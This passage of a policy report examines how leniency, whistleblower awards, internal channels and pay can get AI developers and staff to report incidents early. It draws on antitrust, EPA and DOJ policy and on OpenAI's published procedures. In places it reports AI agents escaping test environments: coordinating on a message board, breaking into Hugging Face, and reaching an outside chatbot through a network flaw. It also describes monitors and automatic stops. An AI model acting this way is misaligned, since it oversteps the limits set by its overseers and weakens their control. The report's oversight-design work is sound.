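US antitrust law provides the best-known test of leniency. From 1978, a company in a cartel (rivals that secretly fix prices) could ask the Justice Department for leniency, but prosecutors had wide discretion and only about one company a year applied. In August 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first cartel member to confess before an investigation began. It also extended leniency to that company's directors, officers and employees if they confessed and cooperated. Applications rose to more than one a month.

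More confessions could simply mean more cartels. Nathan Miller tested this in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using 20 years of federal cases. If leniency makes cartels easier to catch, discoveries should jump at first. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer cartels left to find. Miller found both changes. Using a model, he estimated that the detection rate rose by about 62% and the rate at which cartels form fell by about 59%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about undiscovered cartels, but the pattern is hard to explain by better policing alone.

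Cartel members hurry to report because only one of them can be first. An AI developer that hides an escape usually has no co-conspirator to race, but its own staff could report to the authorities before it does.

Since 2022 the Justice Department has also required cartel members seeking leniency to report promptly after discovering the cartel. Under its guidance, a company discovers a cartel when its board or lawyers first hear of it. If the same definition applied to AI incidents, engineers could know about an incident for weeks before the company would count as having discovered it.

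Under the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) audit policy, which began in 1995, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA can still take back whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. The company has 21 days to disclose the violation, starting as soon as any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that one may have occurred. It normally has 60 days to correct it. An AI rule could copy the "any employee" test but set a much shorter deadline for disclosure.

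Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations under the policy later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators inspected these facilities less often after they disclosed, and the improvement seems to have justified this. But the facilities chose to disclose, so some may have been improving anyway.

Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or other enforcement action, and when the EPA offered them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits Arlen and Kraakman's view that leniency needs a credible penalty behind it. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, however, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found that companies mostly used the EPA's disclosure policy to confess minor breaches, such as missing paperwork, while inspectors found more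 serious ones. Without audits to check reports against, an AI regulator may likewise grant generous penalty reductions for reports of minor breaches.

### The Justice Department's current offer

Different parts of the Justice Department offered companies different terms for reporting their own crimes until 10 March 2026, when the department adopted one policy for all corporate crimes except antitrust (Justice Department, *Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*). The policy has three tiers (National Law Review, *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, 2026).

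| What the company did | What it can expect |
|---|---|
| Disclosed voluntarily, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, with no aggravating circumstances | No prosecution |
| Cooperated and fixed the problem, but its report did not fully qualify or the case was too serious | An agreement not to prosecute, lasting under three years, with 50–75% off the fine |
| Met neither standard | At prosecutors' discretion, up to 50% off the fine |

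Companies that qualify for the top tier of leniency used to get a presumption that the US Department of Justice would not prosecute them, and now get something close to a guarantee, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Just over a week after announcing the policy, the department declined to prosecute the French medical device company Balt over foreign bribery. That decision shows that the department will honour the offer, but it doesn't show that companies now report misconduct sooner.

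Mondaq's *Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision*, by lawyers who advise on such cases, argues that companies also weigh the cost of an investigation, often millions of dollars, and the chance that the government would never have found out. That chance has been high for foreign bribery and very low for False Claims Act cases. An escape inside a private test system probably resembles bribery in this respect.

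The offer has other gaps for an AI developer. It covers only crimes, and an agent's escape may not be one. The company must also report the crime to the right part of the Justice Department. A report to another federal agency or a state generally does not qualify, although prosecutors can make exceptions for reports made in good faith, according to Mondaq's *U.S. DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy*. A developer that told only California's Office of Emergency Services could not count on federal leniency.

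The policy also protects only companies, and the department says it wants the disclosures so it can pursue the individuals responsible. An engineer who had made a criminal mistake would have good reason to hide it from an employer that could gain leniency for itself by handing over the evidence. Antitrust leniency is better designed for early reporting because it protects cooperating staff as well as the company.

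### Setting the two deadlines against each other

In August 2024 the Justice Department began a three-year trial of paying people who report certain corporate crimes. Awards can reach 30% of the first $100 million in net forfeited proceeds, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The department changed its leniency rules at the same time. Previously, a company lost its best chance of avoiding prosecution if a whistleblower reached prosecutors first, as Covington (2024) explained. Now, if the whistleblower also reported internally, the company keeps that chance as long as it reports the misconduct to prosecutors within 120 days of the internal report.

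This exception gives the company a reason to want internal reports, because it allows the company time to respond when an employee reports both internally and to prosecutors. If the employee goes only to prosecutors, the exception does not apply and the company may not be the first to report. An employee who reports internally first may also qualify for a larger award, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *New DOJ Corporate Whistleblower Awards Program*.

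According to Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the 2026 policy requires disclosure "as soon as reasonably practicable", with 120 days as the outer limit, and prosecutors can reject a report as late even within that limit. A company therefore can't treat the 120 days as permission to wait.

Even so, these periods suit fraud much better than AI. If a 120-day period had started with the OpenAI alert of 27 June, it would have ended on 25 October, more than three months after the break-in. An AI law could use the same mechanism with much shorter periods.

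| Time since the internal report | The engineer | The company |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Gets a dated receipt that fixes his or her claim to an award | Has 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| Up to 72 hours | Can go to the regulator, but does not need to in order to keep the award | Gets full leniency if it reports |
| 72 hours to 7 days | Must tell the regulator to keep the award, if the company has not | Gets half the leniency, but only if it reports before the engineer does |
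| After 7 days | Loses the award but keeps protection against retaliation | Gets no leniency |

The engineer has a reason to report internally at once, because the receipt secures the award before a colleague can claim it. The company then has a reason to report within 72 hours, because it knows the engineer will soon have to go to the regulator. For the June alert, the company's period would have ended on 30 June and the engineer's on 4 July, a week before the break-in began. This assumes somebody recognised the message board as reportable, which the on-call staff may not have done.

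The engineer's deadline also reduces the leniency needed to get the company to confess. Suppose the company faces a fine of $10 million and a 20% chance of discovery. Staying silent has an expected cost of $2 million, so the company will confess only if the reduced fine is below that. If there is also a 70% chance that the engineer will go to the regulator, the total chance of discovery rises to 76% and the expected cost of silence to $7.6 million. The regulator could then set the reduced fine at several million dollars and still expect the company to confess.

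However, the award must not depend on the fine. A company that confesses within 72 hours would pay little or nothing, so an engineer entitled to 30% of the fine would have a reason to hope the company stayed silent. A fixed award, paid whether the company or the engineer tells the regulator, would leave both better off if the company reported quickly.

A manager could still spend the 72 hours persuading the engineer that the event did not matter. One way to prevent this is to automatically send the regulator a sealed copy of the internal report, which the regulator would open only if the company had not reported in time. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic (2012) call this kind of arrangement an information escrow. The engineer would have to find the courage to report only once, and a manager could not suppress the report because the regulator would already have a copy.

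## Running the internal channel and checking that reports come early

The company's 72-hour period, the engineer's award and the regulator's sealed copy all begin with an internal report. A developer therefore needs a channel that staff will use on the day they see something odd, and a way to check that they do.

### From the first doubt to a recorded answer

The channel should accept reports from staff who are unsure how serious an event is. An engineer can write in a minute that an agent reached an unexpected server, but will wait if they must first decide whether the event raised the risk of a catastrophe.

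Every report should go to one place, because separate lines for security, safety and misconduct make the reporter classify an event that nobody yet understands. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board in May, and on-call staff learned of it while investigating an alert on 27 June. If both observations had been recorded in a single searchable log, the people who handled a separate alert on 5 July could have found them.

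On-call staff should be able to stop a run without asking anyone. That power alone would have changed nothing on 27 June, because the staff who investigated that day's alert advised that the test need not stop. A run should also stop by default if an agent reaches a system outside its task, and restarting it should require a written reason from someone who does not work on the launch. That default would have done more on 27 June. A needless stop wastes some computing time, but this is a much smaller loss than a break-in.

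The person who receives the report should have no stake in the release date. They should answer by a deadline, perhaps 24 hours for an escape and three days for a general warning, and record the decision, the reasons and who made it. A reporter who gets no answer, or an inadequate one, should be able to go to a committee of the board without a manager's permission. Staff who fear their manager need a way to report anonymously that still lets the recipient ask them questions. The company should tell the reporter what it did, since people who never hear back tend to stop reporting.

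OpenAI has published enough for a comparison with this list. The table draws on its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which describes the company's safeguards from training to release.

| Part of the channel | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Low threshold | Staff unsure whether something is misconduct should report it anyway; they should normally try ordinary discussion first with AI safety concerns |
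| One place to report | The compliance team takes concerns that staff escalate; a separate process handles incidents that may need publishing |
| Power to stop a run | Work stops automatically if monitors see a model reach the internet; a central control halts model output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Recipient outside the launch team | The compliance team, which consults experts on the subject |
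| Deadline for an answer | For misconduct, an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days; none for AI safety concerns |
| Route to the board | The compliance team can pass a concern to the board's safety committee |
| Anonymous option | A hotline for written or spoken reports, with two-way contact |
| Feedback | The compliance team tells the reporter when its review ends |

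*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, praised the new deadlines. But the deadlines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct, so an engineer worried about an agent has no date by which to expect a reply unless SB 53's monthly updates apply.

The review's narrow purpose is a bigger weakness. Under the policy, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making a safety decision with enough information, but it does not have to assess whether the decision is a good one. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had already reached the right people, who had read the warning and chosen to carry on. The compliance team could have closed that case without changing anything. AIWI also found no right of appeal and no direct route to the board's committee for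 staff who disagree with the outcome.

### What the companies have put in writing

OpenAI has published more about how its staff can raise concerns than its rivals have. According to AIWI, it was the first frontier developer to release its policy on raising concerns, in October 2024, and it expanded the policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Anthropic has published a narrower policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety framework. An engineer there who sees an escape that breaks no company commitment may be unsure whether the policy covers it. AIWI found no published policy from Google DeepMind or Meta as of January 2026.

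| Company | Policy on raising concerns | Published on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covers any good-faith concern about AI safety | Target times for making incidents public, and several batches of cases |
| Anthropic | Covers breaches of its safety framework | Four cases of its models getting into outside systems |
| Google DeepMind | None as of January 2026 | A conditional promise to inform governments |
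| Meta | None as of January 2026 | A case from testing |

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found no framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. The company aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a capability level that posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim concerns what a model can do, so an engineer who sees an agent escape would still need to know whom to contact.

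OpenAI added a second process in September 2026. Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, any employee can flag a case in which a model went against its instructions or safety limits. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish a case can take it to senior leaders.

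Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* points out that complex cases have no fixed timetable. These generally include cases that affect other companies, so incidents like the Hugging Face break-in go on the slowest track. OpenAI can publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it has not promised to.

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models and keep them from hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.

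None of the four gives staff a way to raise a concern. However, the board committee will receive reports from the teams that run the controls, and a company could interpret this as letting its on-call staff report directly to the board. Nobody can force a company to do so. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*).

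### Do staff use these channels?

AIWI found no commitment in OpenAI's policy to measure how well its channel works or publish regular figures on its use, so outsiders have to judge the channel from individual cases.

The first six incidents that OpenAI published under its new framework give a baseline for the time between discovery and publication. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company discovered one on 9 August, 38 days before publication on 16 September. It discovered another on 9 July, 69 days before publication, and at least three on 25 May, 114 days before. Three discoveries on one day look more like the result of a search through old records than of separate reports by staff.

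Discovery could also be slow. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports an October 2025 upload of a file to the public internet. This appears to be the similar upload that Financial Express lists, in which case nobody at OpenAI noticed it for about seven months. A target of six business days does not shorten that part of the delay.

In a later case, on 20 September, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor caught it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 19 July case took five and a half hours. The time went on deciding whether to stop, not on switching off, so the 35-second halt does little to shorten it.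 Automatic stops should shorten it when a model reaches the internet, but someone still has to report anything the monitors do not recognise.

Whether people at OpenAI feel free to do that is disputed. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three blamed their dismissal on speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. No public evidence settles which account is right. None of the three is known to have used the hotline, so the dismissals don't show how OpenAI treats people who do, but they may still discourage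 colleagues from reporting.

Outside assessors could offer staff another route. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations study its models from inside the company, partly to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That does little for an engineer who wants to approach an assessor quietly, because the assessor must already know whom to ask for.

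### Launch dates and managers' pay

A good form and a quick reply will not help much if a report costs the manager a bonus. AI developers publish little about how they pay managers, so outsiders can't tell how common launch bonuses are. The best evidence of pressure is the OpenAI executives' reply to the two employees, which cited the release date. California more broadly accuses OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)), an accusation OpenAI disputes.

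Companies can put a manager's pay at risk by holding back pay not yet received, such as unvested shares, or by clawing back money already paid. California limits when employers can take back wages, so holding back shares is usually simpler there.

The earlier example of the manager with a waiver and a launch bonus of 50 shows how much pay would have to be at risk. The chance of discovery is again 20% unless the table gives another figure.

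| Change by the company | Loss from reporting | Expected loss from silence | The manager... |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | stays silent |
| Puts another 100 of deferred pay at risk for concealment | 80 | 70 | stays silent |
| Puts another 200 at risk | 80 | 90 | reports |
| Runs audits that raise the chance of discovery to 40% | 80 | 100 | reports |
| Pays the launch bonus even if the manager's report delays the launch | 30 | 50 | reports |

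The company would have to put more than 150 at risk, three times the launch bonus, to get the same result as paying the bonus anyway. Deferred pay is more useful with executives, whose shares can be worth far more than any one bonus. It works better if the company holds it for several years, because more incidents will have come to light by then.

The reason a manager loses pay matters more than the amount. Managers should lose pay for concealing an incident, ignoring a report or punishing the person who made it, but not for the incident itself.

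Under pressure from sales targets, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Several former employees said that the bank dismissed them after they called its ethics line. Once the scandal was public, the board cancelled or clawed back about $69 million from the chief executive and $67 million from the head of retail banking. These sums were large enough to get an executive's attention, but the board acted years too late to make anyone report early.

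Rewarding low incident counts is no better. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010, citing a low overall incident rate, even though an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people that year. An AI developer could instead tie part of a manager's bonus to how quickly the team reports incidents and responds, which the manager can improve without hiding anything.

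### Tumbler Ridge: what happened after a flag

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police. The case involved a dangerous user rather than an agent breaking out of a test, but OpenAI faced the same choice about whether to warn someone outside the company.

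British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Victims and their families have sued separately. No court has made findings yet, and some of the claims are much better supported than others.

| Step | Account | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, June 2025 | OpenAI's automated system picked out the account for gun violence and attack planning | That OpenAI flagged the account is well established; the wording comes from the victims' suits |
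| Review | Safety staff saw a credible risk and recommended telling the police | Alleged in the lawsuits |
| Decision | Leaders refused because the case did not meet a higher threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat | OpenAI did not tell the police, and Altman has apologised for that; who refused is in dispute |
| Afterwards | OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter used a second one | Reported by several outlets |

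The province, relying on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, says that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The victims' suits instead attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The public record supports a fairly clear account of the flag but does not establish who made the decision.

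A signed and dated answer to the safety team would have settled that question. It would protect Lehane if Kwon is right, and expose whoever did refuse. It might also have changed the decision, because a person who has to sign a refusal is likely to read the file more carefully.

Setting the threshold for calling the police is harder. Chatbot users write about violence for many innocent reasons, and a company that feared a lawsuit over every missed threat might send the police too many private conversations, much as banks over-report suspicious transactions. A company can reasonably require more evidence before calling the police than before telling a colleague. But if the people who read the conversations recommend a warning, one executive's refusal should not be final. The case could go within a day to someone outside the chain of command, and any new fact, such as a second account belonging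 to the same user, should reopen it.

Nobody can know whether one phone call could have prevented the shooting, as the province asserts, because that depends on what the police would have done. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), OpenAI's privacy policy allowed but did not require it to share the user's details with the authorities. The suits now make refusing to do so look expensive. They could also lead a company's lawyers to tell reviewers to stop writing recommendations, so a regulator should require the written record rather than leave it to the company.

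### Measuring whether reports come early

A developer can follow five measures, and a regulator could ask for all of them.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first observation to internal report | The slowest tenth of reports take days | People may misremember when they first noticed, so the start should come from logs where possible |
| Share of incidents that outsiders found first | It rises | Incidents that nobody has found are missing |
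| Near misses reported per serious incident | It falls | More serious incidents also lower it |
| Share of reports answered on time with a decision | Staff wait, or get only an acknowledgement | A quick "no" counts as an answer |
| Share of planted test events that staff report | It is low, or differs sharply between teams | Planted events may be easier to spot than real ones |

Suppose two teams each had two serious incidents last year, but one reported 60 near misses and the other reported four. The second team may have been unlucky, but more likely its staff didn't report all their near misses. Safety managers sometimes quote a ratio of 300 harmless accidents to each serious injury, from a 1931 book, but later researchers have found no fixed ratio, so it is best to compare a team with its own past and with similar teams.

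Reports from outsiders need answers too. Independent researchers told The New York Times that OpenAI at first disregarded the security flaws they reported, while OpenAI said it had acted immediately. A log of when each report was received and answered would show who is right.

Planting events is the only one of the five measures for which the company knows how many events there were to report. Airports similarly test screeners by adding a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. A developer could plant a log entry that shows an agent contacting an unknown server, or a note from one agent to another in a shared folder. OpenAI already has its strongest models attack the company's own containment, and it could use some of those attempts as planted events.

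Staff should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. One person outside the team needs a list of the tests, so that nobody calls a regulator about a fake escape. The results should never count against an individual, or staff will fear the tests and perhaps the channel too.

Suppose that staff report 14 of 20 planted events within a day, which is 70%. With only 20 events, luck plays a large part. A standard formula for the 95% interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is

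(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.7, n is 20 and z is 1.96. This gives 0.67 ± 0.19, or roughly 48% to 85%. The company can rule out a team that reports nearly everything, but it cannot tell whether staff miss one event in six or one in two. If they reported 70 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

Seventeen reports from the next 20 events would therefore be only weak evidence that reporting had improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 85%, the company would need about 120 planted events in each period. In the short run, it can learn more from the six events that went unreported. If four people never saw the event, the company should improve its alerts. If they saw it but told only a colleague, it should examine the internal channel.

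The same figures help to interpret a rising number of reports, which can be good news, as it probably was in Edmondson's hospital units. Suppose staff reported 8 of 20 planted events in spring and 14 of 20 in summer, while their reports of real events rose from 20 to 35. If real events are as easy to notice as planted ones, staff reported about 40% of them in spring and 70% in summer, which implies about 50 real events in each season. The rise would then come from staff reporting a larger share of events.

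The estimate is rough, since the summer interval alone runs from 41 to 73 events. The other measures can help. If reports also arrive sooner and outsiders find a smaller share of incidents first, better reporting is the likely explanation. If outsiders find a larger share first and staff take longer to report, the company probably has more incidents.
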